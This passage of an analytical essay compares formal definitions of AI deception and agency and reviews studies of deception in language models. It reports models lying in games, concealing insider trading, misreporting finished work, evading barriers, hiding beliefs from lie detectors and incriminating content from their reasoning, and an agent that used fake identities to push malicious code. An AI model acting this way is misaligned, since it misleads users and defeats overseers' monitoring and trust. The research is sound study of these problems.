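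The last step gives the expected answer for an odd reason. S has observed that it is weak, so anyone would say it knows this. But by the behavioural test, S believes neither that it is weak nor that it is strong, because it would do the same thing in either case. The definition can therefore class an honest mistake as deception. Suppose a weak army's general receives a false report that the army is strong, and would have defended whatever the report said. The general is as sincerely mistaken as the umpire, but does not count as believing the report, and so counts as a deceiver. The 2024 definition of intention would avoid this result, because it considers each setting separately. An honest general with the same report would also have defended, so a guarantee that T will not attack makes no difference in that setting.

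### The same bluff in signalling theory

Philosophers and biologists also define deception using *sender-receiver games*, an approach they developed for animals that may have no beliefs or intentions. In these games, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees the signal and acts. A signal carries information if it changes the probabilities the receiver should assign to the possible states.

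In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* (2019), Fallis and Lewis discuss Brian Skyrms's influential 2010 definition of deception. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and it benefits the sender in a way that harms the receiver.

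Fallis and Lewis think Skyrms's definition covers too much. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability that the ball is under the first cup rises from 1/3 to 1/2, even if it is really under the second. Skyrms would have to call this evidence misleading, though it only rules out a wrong answer. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They also drop the requirement that the receiver be harmed, since people tell white lies for the listener's good. They require only that the sender benefit in a way that makes the misleading signal no accident.

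In the war game there are just two states, so the two accounts of "misleading" agree: a signal misleads T about a weak S if it raises the probability that S is strong. Let *b* be the probability that a weak S defends. By Bayes' rule,

P(strong | defends) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*b*)

| How often a weak S defends | P(strong) before the signal | P(strong) after S defends | Deception in signalling theory? | Deception in the causal game? |
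|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 0.9 | 0.989 | Yes | Yes |
| 50% of the time | 0.9 | 0.947 | Yes | Yes |
| Always | 0.9 | 0.9 | No | Yes |

At the equilibrium, S defends whatever its type, so T learns nothing from seeing it defend. Fallis and Lewis call a signal sent in every state "simply uninformative". By their definition and Skyrms's, a weak army deceives T if it bluffs half the time but not if it always bluffs.

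The disagreement mirrors the ambiguity Carnap found in "confirms". T does best not to attack whenever the probability that S is strong is above one half, so T counts as believing that S is strong when the probability exceeds that threshold, as in absolute confirmation. The signalling definitions require the signal to *raise* the probability, as in incremental confirmation. With a prior of 0.9, T already counts as believing that S is strong before S does anything.

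T's payoffs set the threshold for belief, so T can lose a belief without receiving new evidence. If T got 10 points instead of 1 for attacking a weak army, attacking would earn 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average and holding back only 0.9. T would attack and would no longer "believe" that S was strong, although it would still assign that a probability of 0.9.

### Which verdict is closer to ordinary use

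The two approaches also compare the bluff with different things. If a weak S were honest, it would retreat and T would learn the truth. The bluff leaves T worse informed than that, but as well informed as it would be with no signal. Ward and colleagues explain condition 2 by saying that T is *caused* to have a false belief, but the condition requires only that T has one. In the war game, T would have held back even if it had seen nothing, so S stops T from losing a false belief it already had.

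According to Fallis and Lewis, Carson calls this sort of thing "keeping someone in the dark" and distinguishes it from deceiving. The causal definition comes from Carson's book, so the formal version seems to depart from its source in its own main example. That isn't decisive, because other philosophers count preventing someone from learning the truth as deception. The signalling definition also loses some similarity to the ordinary concept. Some female fireflies copy the mating flash of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the males have adapted, they can infer from the flash only that one kind of female or the other is present, which is true. Fallis and Lewis admit that the flash still seems deceptive, but conclude that it is not.

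*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the same puzzle, describes a solution that Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett proposed. They take a signal's meaning from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. When S is strong, both sides want T to hold back, and S defends. So "defend" plausibly means "I am strong", and a weak S that defends sends a false message even if T's probabilities stay the same. This restores the causal verdict, but on the grounds that the message is false.

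The convergence argument that supported the definition of computability therefore cannot be made here, because the definitions disagree about the example Ward and colleagues chose to illustrate theirs. The essay quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's suggestion that there may be "no neat, unitary concept" behind our judgements of what is deceptive. Carnap would remedy this by splitting the explicandum into two concepts, one for exploiting a target's false working assumption and another for making a target's beliefs less accurate.

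Each account is exact about something the other leaves open. Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that there is no agreement on how to measure inaccuracy across three or more states, or on exactly when a sender's benefit makes a misleading signal no accident. The causal definition needs no such measure, but it requires the analyst to know the agents' payoffs and policies, and Ward and colleagues concede that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

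Part of the disagreement comes from how much T knows. At the equilibrium, T's policy is a best response to S's, as though T knew that weak armies bluff. If T wrongly thought that only strong armies defend, seeing S defend would raise T's probability that S is strong from 0.9 to 1, and the bluff would be deception under every definition. People who fall for a trick are often mistaken in this way, but an ordinary causal game assumes that all the agents know what game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (2025) extends the diagrams to agents with mistaken beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs.

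### The experiments of 2023

The 2023 abstract contains no theorems. Its examples are meant to show that the definition captures the philosophical concept, which is evidence of similarity. The obvious place to look for signs of fruitfulness is *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), which turns the definition into a program. The program checks every possible setting of a game and reports deception if all the conditions hold in at least one of them.

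They trained S with a simple form of reinforcement learning in two games, while T kept a fixed policy. One was the war game. In the other, S knows a number *X*, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and T bets on it after seeing a report from S. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten S gains more if T bets on the next number up (or on 0 if *X* is 2). S can do best by reporting the wrong number on those occasions, and T still does best by trusting the report, because it is right 90% of the time. This would also be deception under the signalling definitions, because a false report lowers the probability of the true number from 1/3 to 1/10.

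Sahbane and colleagues compared three ways of training S:

- With no safeguard, S learned the deceptive policy in both games.
- With a *path-specific objective*, they removed the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that S could gain nothing by influencing T. S learned the honest policy in the war game. In the betting game it learned nothing, because influencing T was its only way to score.
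- With a *shield*, the program checked each better-scoring policy and rejected it if it was deceptive. S learned the best honest policy in both games.

The shield did better in the betting game because it let S influence T honestly. Testing for deception has this advantage over forbidding all influence. But the games were tiny, and Sahbane and colleagues say the best policies are easy to work out without training. They also note that each game lasted a single step, that the shield needs a safe policy to start from, and that checking every setting may be infeasible in larger problems.

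### Would a test of truthfulness have been enough?

The experiments did not compare the full definition with a simpler rule, but the games are small enough to make the comparison by hand. Suppose the shield had ignored beliefs and intentions and rejected any policy under which S sends a false message. In the war game, this rules out every policy under which a weak S defends. Two fixed policies remain: the honest one, worth 2.8 points, and always retreating, worth 0.1 because T always attacks. In the betting game, only the policy of always reporting *X* remains. S would therefore have learned the same honest policies as it did with the full definition.

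In both games S knows the truth and its message always arrives intact, so the conditions that separate deception from mere falsehood made no difference.

An earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), gives a test of truthfulness that does not require knowing what a message means, so it can be applied to actions such as "defend" that are not statements. S's policy is truthful about a variable if it leads T to act as T would have acted after observing the variable directly. In the war game, T never attacks when S always defends, but would attack 10% of the time if it could see S's type, so always defending is not truthful. The test does not refer to what either agent believes or intends.

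The 2022 paper also has theorems. It defines an *incentive to signal*. Roughly, S has this incentive if S influences T's decision at the equilibrium and would lose that influence if T could observe the variable. Ward and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal, S has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. They also prove that if S can affect T's score only through T's decision, a truthful policy gives T the highest score it can get. In the war game, T averages 0.9 when S always defends and 1 when S is honest. Ward and colleagues present these results as desirable properties of their definition, so the proofs mostly show that it behaves as intended, but the 2023 definition lacks even these.

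The later definition better meets Carnap's criterion of similarity. Under the 2022 version, the honest submarine would have an incentive to deceive, because noise sometimes stops T from acting as though it had seen the minefield. The 2022 version also covers an AI system that withholds a report it has never read. Ward and colleagues recognised that this version was very broad and planned to narrow it by adding intention.

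An experiment based on the submarine example could have shown that the full definition is worth its complexity. If noise sometimes corrupted S's reports in the betting game, a shield based on the 2022 test would reject even the honest policy, while one based on the three conditions should accept it. A shield that only compared S's report with *X* before sending the report would also accept the honest policy, so the experiment would also need cases in which S itself was misinformed.

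### What the separate conditions tell an experimenter

The best defence of the definition is that an experimenter can use its parts to decide what to vary. If a system misleads someone, the experimenter can change whether the message can still affect the target's decision, what the target already knows, or what the system has been told. Counting false statements would not lead an experimenter to any of these comparisons.

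*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* later made such a comparison, using games in which some messages came too late to influence the other player. In these games, 11 of 18 language models misreported their own move significantly more often when the message could still have an effect. This result is relevant to condition 1.

Shkolnikov varied what the target knew. Two models played the role of a trading system that had used inside information, and a manager then asked about it. One model's preference for concealing the source was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know it than when the manager did, and the other's was 13 points higher, although concealment brought no financial gain. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording, falling to 8 points and 1 point when the questions were phrased negatively.

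The causal-game definition is only partly responsible for these results. The study of 18 models cites work by Ward and colleagues from 2023, but leaves intention out of its definition because researchers do not yet know whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Shkolnikov makes similar distinctions without citing the causal-game definition. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment with the social deduction game *Among Us*, mentions causal-game definitions as background but treats deception as shifting other players' beliefs and votes, which is closer to the signalling approach. Carson's one-sentence account had already separated the deceiver's intention, the target's false belief and the deceiver's own disbelief. The causal model adds a precise way to specify which variable an experimenter changes and which ones stay fixed.

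Condition 3 is the hardest to use this way. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with its context. A tester might give a model false information to see whether it then misleads people sincerely, but this may only give the model a different role to play, as with the tests of intention.

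## Deception as defined in tests of language models

Researchers who test language models usually want a definition of deception that they can apply to a transcript. Many of their definitions leave out intention, and some also leave out the speaker's beliefs. The extra conditions in the causal-game definition are justified only if they let testers measure or predict more than these simpler definitions do.

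### Definitions by behaviour and by effect

In a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues defined AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. As Shkolnikov points out, an AI system can meet this definition without having beliefs or goals of its own. Park and colleagues can therefore group together poker bluffs, flattery and frauds that people commit with AI's help. That suits a catalogue of risks, since the amount a victim loses doesn't depend on the system's internal workings.

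*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) follows Park and colleagues in defining deception by observable behaviour. The researchers gave 38 language models the transcript of an invented party game at its decisive moment. The model is secretly the leader of the Fascist team, the other players demand to know its allegiance, and an honest answer will probably lose it the game. Every model lied at least once. This criterion is easy to meet, because some models had many chances and people normally lie in such games.

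DeLeeuw and colleagues then looked for something the lies had in common inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features that another AI system labels by topic. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. Turning down a feature about bananas stopped Llama 3.3 70B from mentioning bananas, but turning down deception features did not stop it from lying. Zoologists valued *piscis* because the animals it covers have many other properties in common. Either the cases covered by a behavioural definition of deception do not have that much in common, or the labels are wrong, and we cannot tell which from this experiment.

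Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, give a *functional* definition based on the study of animal signals. A sender emits a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit;
2. the action is a rational response to the receiver's belief;
3. the belief conflicts with what the sender believes, whether or not it is false.

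The definition drops intention, but condition 3 still refers to the sender's belief, so a tester has to find out what the model believes. Oddly, the condition also lets a true statement count as deception. Suppose a travel assistant wrongly believes that a museum closes at five, tells a user that it closes at six, and earns a fee when the user books a ticket. If the museum closes at six, the user has learned the truth, yet all three conditions hold. For *sustained* deception over many steps, however, the survey requires the receiver's beliefs to diverge from reality, so a long series of such messages would not count.

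Condition 1 is easy to meet, because the benefit can be indirect and delayed. The survey's examples include continued use and positive evaluations, which a model may get from any answer that users like. To separate strategy from accidental error, such as an invented citation that happens to impress someone, *AI Deception* adds three signs: the signal becomes more likely when it benefits the sender, it recurs in similar situations, and controlled interventions show that it changes what the receiver believes and does. These signs are more useful than the formal statement, because a tester can look for them without first deciding what the model believes.

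### Belief misalignment

A tester can also ignore the speaker's mind and measure what happens to the listener. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, count a speaker as deceptive if the listener would have done better without hearing from the speaker. (Their printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, so read literally it classes helpful speakers as deceptive.) "Doing better" can mean earning more reward or having more accurate beliefs. They asked 50 people to rate how deceptive short exchanges were in three settings. In all three, the ratings correlated more strongly with the listener's loss of accuracy than with the loss of reward. When the speaker was selling a house, the correlations were 0.67 for accuracy and 0.34 for reward. This supports Fallis and Lewis's decision to drop Skyrms's requirement that deception harm the receiver.

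Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, keep only the accuracy part. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is

(listener's error after the conversation − listener's error before it) / number of messages from the speaker

The error is the sum, over a list of facts, of the gap between the listener's belief in each fact and its truth value. The belief is a number from 0 to 1, and the truth value is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false.

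Belief misalignment lets a speaker offset lies with unrelated truths. Suppose a house has no garage but is near a station, and the buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each feature, so the total error is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The seller sends one message claiming that there is a garage, which raises the buyer's belief in the garage to 0.9. The error is now 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, so belief misalignment is 0.4. If the same message had also truthfully mentioned the station and raised that belief to 0.9, the error would have been 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Belief misalignment would then be 0, although the buyer would still expect a garage. The measure does give a definite answer to a question Fallis and Lewis left open, which is how to measure inaccuracy when there are many possibilities.

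To test the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to one another. One played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a negotiator, and another played an unsuspecting listener. Other models judged the messages and estimated the listener's beliefs. Twenty people then rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness, and the researchers compared five measures with these ratings.

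| Measure | What it records | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Growth in the listener's error | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of any change in the listener's beliefs | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of messages that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of messages that contain false information | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | Judge model's rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

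Belief misalignment correlated best with human ratings, but this is less impressive because deceptive regret came close. Deceptive regret ignores the truth, so a message that corrects a false belief can score as high as one that creates it. It could come this close only if most changes of belief in these conversations made beliefs less accurate, or if people were partly rating how persuasive the speaker was. The sample was also only 60 conversations, so a rough 95% interval for the top correlation runs from 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the correlation for deceptive regret. Agreement with human ratings is evidence of similarity, which is only one of Carnap's criteria.

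A failed prediction is better evidence of the measure's fruitfulness. Abdulhai and colleagues expected *instruction tuning*, the extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, to reduce deception. In the nutrition task, the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored lower than the raw version, at 0.13 against 0.44. But in the house-selling task it scored higher, at 0.49 against 0.37, and the tuned version of the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.67 against the raw version's 0.20. The measure let the researchers state a general hypothesis and find that it was false, which is much of what Carnap wanted from a fruitful concept.

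They also trained the raw Llama 3.1 8B to sell houses with low belief misalignment. It scored 0.11, 77.6% below the instruction-tuned version's 0.49. It also succeeded less at the task (0.40 compared with 0.53), although the researchers describe this as no significant sacrifice. A milder method, fine-tuning on filtered conversations, reached 0.25 with almost no loss of success. The training rewarded low belief misalignment, so the 77.6% reduction shows that the training worked on that measure. People would have to rate the new conversations to show that the model had become more honest, especially since a model can lower its score by adding truths to its lies.

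Belief misalignment is a more practical measure than the causal-game definition. A tester needs a conversation, a list of facts and a model to estimate the listener's beliefs, whereas Sahbane and colleagues needed to know every payoff in two tiny games. But belief misalignment treats an honest mistake like a lie. That made no difference here, because the speakers' prompts contained the true facts. If the researchers had given some sellers a false description of the house, sellers who sincerely repeated it would have scored as badly as liars, and the researchers would have needed the causal-game condition about the speaker's own belief to tell them apart.

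### Shkolnikov's coin flips and four errors

Shkolnikov illustrates the problem with defining deceit by outcomes alone using a machine that tosses two coins. One coin determines whether the machine trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs, it trades and conceals the fact. A definition based only on outcomes would count those runs as deceitful, though nothing in the machine selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

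This is a good argument against tallying outcomes, but a tester can answer it without studying the machine's mechanism. The machine withholds an admission half the time whether or not it has traded, so it is no more likely to withhold one when it has something to conceal. It therefore lacks one of the signs of strategy in *AI Deception*. A table of outcomes is enough to show this, just as comparing *a* with *b* shows whether a mouse responds to the cheese.

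Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information that the system has, with the intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Researchers can wrongly infer deceit in four ways:

- *Deferred commitment*: they treat a model's later report of a choice as evidence that it had already made the choice.
- *Selection misattribution*: they assume that the model favoured the answer it gave, when random sampling picked an answer it ranked lower.
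- *Utility misattribution*: they find that the model favours a falsehood, and call this deceit without showing that the advantage of misleading someone contributed to it.
- *Emergence misattribution*: they credit the model with inventing a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training supplied.

Shkolnikov tested for these errors in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The weights of both models are public, so Shkolnikov could read the probability of each possible answer before sampling one.

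The clearest result came from a guessing game. Luo and colleagues had asked a model to pick a secret, questioned it at several points, and interpreted its changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov showed the models ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". Such models compute their state from the text so far, which was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice that another lacked. If the models had settled on the same option every time, their later answers would have agreed, but the answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%, and the drift almost disappeared.

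The changing answers in the earlier experiment may therefore show that the model never had a secret, rather than that it lost track of one. But Shkolnikov wrote the "DONE" reply into the transcript and gave the models no chance to reason first, which limits the result. A model that reasons privately could write down its choice and would probably then stick to it, since later answers followed a sampled choice in about 99% of cases after Shkolnikov put it into the transcript.

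Selection misattribution was a smaller problem. The models read an equipment log and answered questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling rule allowed a false answer in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false. If this rate applies to both models, sampling produced false answers in about 5% of all cases for Gemma and 1% for Qwen. A tester who cannot see the probabilities can often avoid the error by asking the same question many times.

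The experiment with the trading system and its manager is the most relevant to deception, but its results are harder to interpret. The models were more willing to conceal the source from a manager who did not already know it, but this difference came mostly from positively worded questions, where it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up to test whether the models were responding to what the manager would believe. The first run failed the checks that the models had understood the situation, and in the second run the condition in which the manager knew part of the story also failed them. The effect might therefore depend on the manager's beliefs or on something else about the wording.

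Shkolnikov's definition also requires an objective. In one test, some prompts told the model to maximise returns, and concealment either saved the trading gains or lost them. A model pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment loses the gains. But the instruction increased concealment in both situations, by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen when concealment saved the gains, and by 3 and 4 points when it lost them. The models might have been imitating a greedy trader rather than pursuing returns. They also failed questions that checked whether they had registered the payoffs, so the test does not show whether they had the objective.

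A final experiment tested whether telling the model how to conceal had an effect beyond giving it an objective and a motive for concealment. The explicit tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that a motive is no substitute for being given the strategy, and that no existing experiment has shown that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself. It is hard to see how any experiment could show this. A trained model has no objectives except those that come from training or a prompt, so if all of these count as external, no evidence could support the claim that deception originates in the model.

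Shkolnikov's work is the best evidence so far that causal distinctions can change what researchers conclude from an experiment. The distinction in this case is between a choice made earlier and a choice made when someone asks. Shkolnikov tested it with a control condition and a simple causal chain from text to state to answer, without using a causal game, an equilibrium or a formal definition of intention.

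### Why deception detectors are hard to evaluate

Some researchers hope to detect deception from a model's internal activity or its answers to follow-up questions. To test a detector, they need examples they already know are deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that they lack such examples.

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead without planning to change anyone's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have planned to mislead its owner, or may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, the simpler explanation seems better. Testers can run similar experiments on language models only if they can change what the model believes about its audience.

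Role-play makes it difficult to judge whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from a test called MASK, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents beneath the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but also described its own stiff posture and adrenaline, as a novelist might. MASK would score the reply as dishonest. But Gemini may have been playing a part, and an actor who speaks false lines does not deceive the audience. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

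A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it maintained that it was Qwen under most questioning. They think the prompt had changed its belief. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, but if Gemini still believed it was Gemini, the same sentence was a lie or a performance.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), written at the UK AI Security Institute, has the narrower target of lying. A model lies if it makes a false statement that it believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. Even this definition excludes many supposed examples. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may say it without any belief about the sky. The paper examines seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and finds limited evidence that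 the models believed the opposite of what they said.

They therefore trained 13 models that deny in their answers what they state in their private reasoning. One model reasons privately that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine endings. In new situations like this, the models trained to hide a belief about gender acted on it 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 27B and 78% of the time when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. This is close to Ward and colleagues' idea that believing something means acting as though it were true.

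Detectors that had worked on models *told* to lie did much worse on these trained models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. The score of a classifier that uses the model's internal activity fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A similar classifier, applied to the activity while the model answers "did you lie?", dropped from 0.81 to 0.65, and one that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions dropped from 0.85 to 0.50. A judge model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave the judge an advantage.

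Without evidence about belief, a poor score could mean that the detector missed the lies or that there were no lies to find. The condition about the speaker's belief helps researchers tell these cases apart, which counting false statements could not do. But the solution is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can only confirm lies that are detectable in some setting. It may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to put incriminating information in it.

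### Definitions in laboratory and government testing

OpenAI's card for Astra, which describes the safety tests for the model's September 2026 release, measures deception by what a model tells its user at the end of a task. In one test, graders look for misleading claims about coding work, such as a false report that the model has finished or checked something. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In another, the model needs a search tool that is unavailable, and it fails if its final message does not say so. Sol failed this test ten times as often as Astra. The card's section on deception does not define belief or intention, so a model that failed to notice the tool was unavailable would count as deceptive, as would one that hid the problem.

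OpenAI gives two reasons for measuring this. Misreporting makes it harder for people to supervise a model, and it may indicate a general tendency to put finishing the task before safety. The second reason implies that models that misreport more should also break more rules. The card's figures fit this prediction. In a separate test, Sol tried to get around a barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI trained Astra to improve on many kinds of behaviour at once. With results from many models, this rough measure could pass the check for successful predictions before any of the formal definitions do.

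Whether testers need a more exact definition depends on what they want to conclude. Cooney and colleagues explain that an auditor looking for bad behaviour can use a detector that responds to anything associated with lying. The auditor needs to know what counts as a belief only when supporting a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". Cooney and colleagues think current detectors are far from supporting such claims.

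The UK AI Security Institute used "deception" in its everyday sense when it reported a serious incident from its own testing in July 2026. According to the legal news service Out-Law, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute said it had not seen "deception of this severity" before, and the statement that Out-Law quotes does not rely on a formal definition.

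The formal definitions would have made the incident harder to classify. The causal-game definition requires the agent to bring about the decision it intended, but this agent sought approval and was refused. The refusal brought it no benefit, so the functional definition in *AI Deception* does not apply either. Belief misalignment would depend on whether the maintainer was ever misled. All three definitions describe successful deception, but a safety tester also needs to count failed attempts.

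## Agency defined as adapting to changed consequences

The causal definitions of intention and deception start from a diagram in which the decisions are already marked. Kenton and colleagues want to use experiments to determine which parts of a system should be marked as decisions. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent under this definition, and the rock is not. Neither could do better in the world as it is, so telling them apart requires knowing what each would do in a different world.

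### A mouse on ice

In the paper's main example, a mouse again starts in the middle of three squares, but it cannot see the cheese and the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it was trying to reach with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

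0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Trying to go left succeeds with probability 0.30. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese is placed as before but the mouse starts slipping on the ice three times out of four. If both things change, going right is best again.

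The ordinary variables are the direction the mouse tries (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which specifies the rule connecting the ordinary variable to its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the 0.75 probability, the mechanism of U is the 0.9 probability, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy. Changing a mechanism is a pre-policy intervention, which lasts long enough for the mouse to learn about it.

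Arrows can also run between mechanisms. If the mouse changes its policy when the experimenter moves the cheese, an arrow runs from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D. Another arrow runs there from the mechanism of X, because the mouse also adapts to the ice. But the mouse cares about slipping only because of the cheese. If the experimenter made the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ended up, it would stop adapting to the ice.

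Kenton and colleagues use this difference to separate what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. They call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if it passes two tests:

- The policy still responds to a change in the variable's mechanism when that variable no longer affects anything else.
- The policy stops responding when the system's own action no longer affects anything.

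The arrow from the cheese passes both, and the arrow from the ice fails the first.

### The discovery algorithm

To find the arrows, an experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, varies one of the two and checks whether the other changes. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check, each under every setting of the other four variables. Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist. The experimenter then tests which of the arrows between mechanisms are terminal. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

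Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure is correct in the following sense. Take a causal game with its decisions and utilities marked, hide the marks, and give the algorithm only the results of interventions. The algorithm will restore the marks if five assumptions hold:

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and includes at least one of each.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent maximises its expected utility.
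3. An agent that has several equally good policies always chooses between them in the same order of preference.
4. Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows running into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

Assumption 2 already contains much of the conclusion. In the proof that the algorithm finds every decision, the experimenter gives the agent a score of 1 for one choice and 0 for the other, then reverses the scores. An agent that maximises expected utility has to switch, so the terminal arrow appears. Assumption 4 is even closer to the conclusion. The algorithm recognises decisions by their incoming terminal arrows, and the assumption is that nothing else has them. Kenton and colleagues say that without it, the algorithm may find decisions that aren't there.

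The theorem therefore shows that experiments can find perfect maximisers, if nothing else behaves like one, and identify what each one maximises. Identifying what is maximised is useful because the mouse's behaviour alone doesn't show whether it wants the cheese or the right-hand square. But the theorem gives no reason to think that a real system that adapts is a maximiser.

This result is a desideratum proof by the test given earlier, because Kenton and colleagues treat the cases where it fails as faults in the algorithm, which they hope to modify. In one case, a robot and a human share the same utility, and the algorithm counts them as one agent. In another, an agent can affect its own score only by changing another agent's policy, and the algorithm labels its action as chance. Both cases break assumption 1.

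They also derive a less obvious consequence from the definition. Many methods in causal machine learning assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. This is reasonable for altitude and temperature, because the same law relates the two in a mountainous country and a flat one. But an agent's policy depends on other mechanisms by definition, so the assumption fails when an agent helped to produce the data. Researchers who use these methods on sociological data, for example, have reason to check it.

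### Thermostats and trained policies

People easily pass the test for agency, because they usually change what they do when someone tells them that its consequences have changed. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

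Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, the policy is fixed and will not adapt if its actions come to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the policy counts as an agent only together with its training. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

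A drawback of this definition is that many more things can count as parts of agents. A plumber who picked the rock because it fitted the pipe would have picked a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and its selection together count as an agent. The definition excludes the rock only if it got there by accident. The same problem arose with the CoinRun agents, where asking what retraining would produce revealed what the training had rewarded, not what the finished policy pursued.

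Language models make it harder to judge whether a trained policy is an agent. A model told in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of saving them may use a different command, and so adapt without retraining. Kenton and colleagues allow an experimenter to inform a person of a change in words and a mouse through repeated trials, but a language model might pass the test with one method and fail it with the other.

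It is hard to say how well this matches ordinary usage, because usage varies so much. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) notes that Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that the word had no single accepted definition. They distinguished a weak notion, which requires autonomy, interaction with other agents, responsiveness and initiative, from a stronger one that adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Kenton and colleagues chose a narrower explicandum than either, namely influence that a system exerts for the sake of its effects. That choice is sensible for a safety analysis, but it excludes some of what companies sell as AI agents.

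### Confusions the definition clears up

The best evidence for the usefulness of mechanism variables is that they exposed errors and ambiguities in earlier diagrams.

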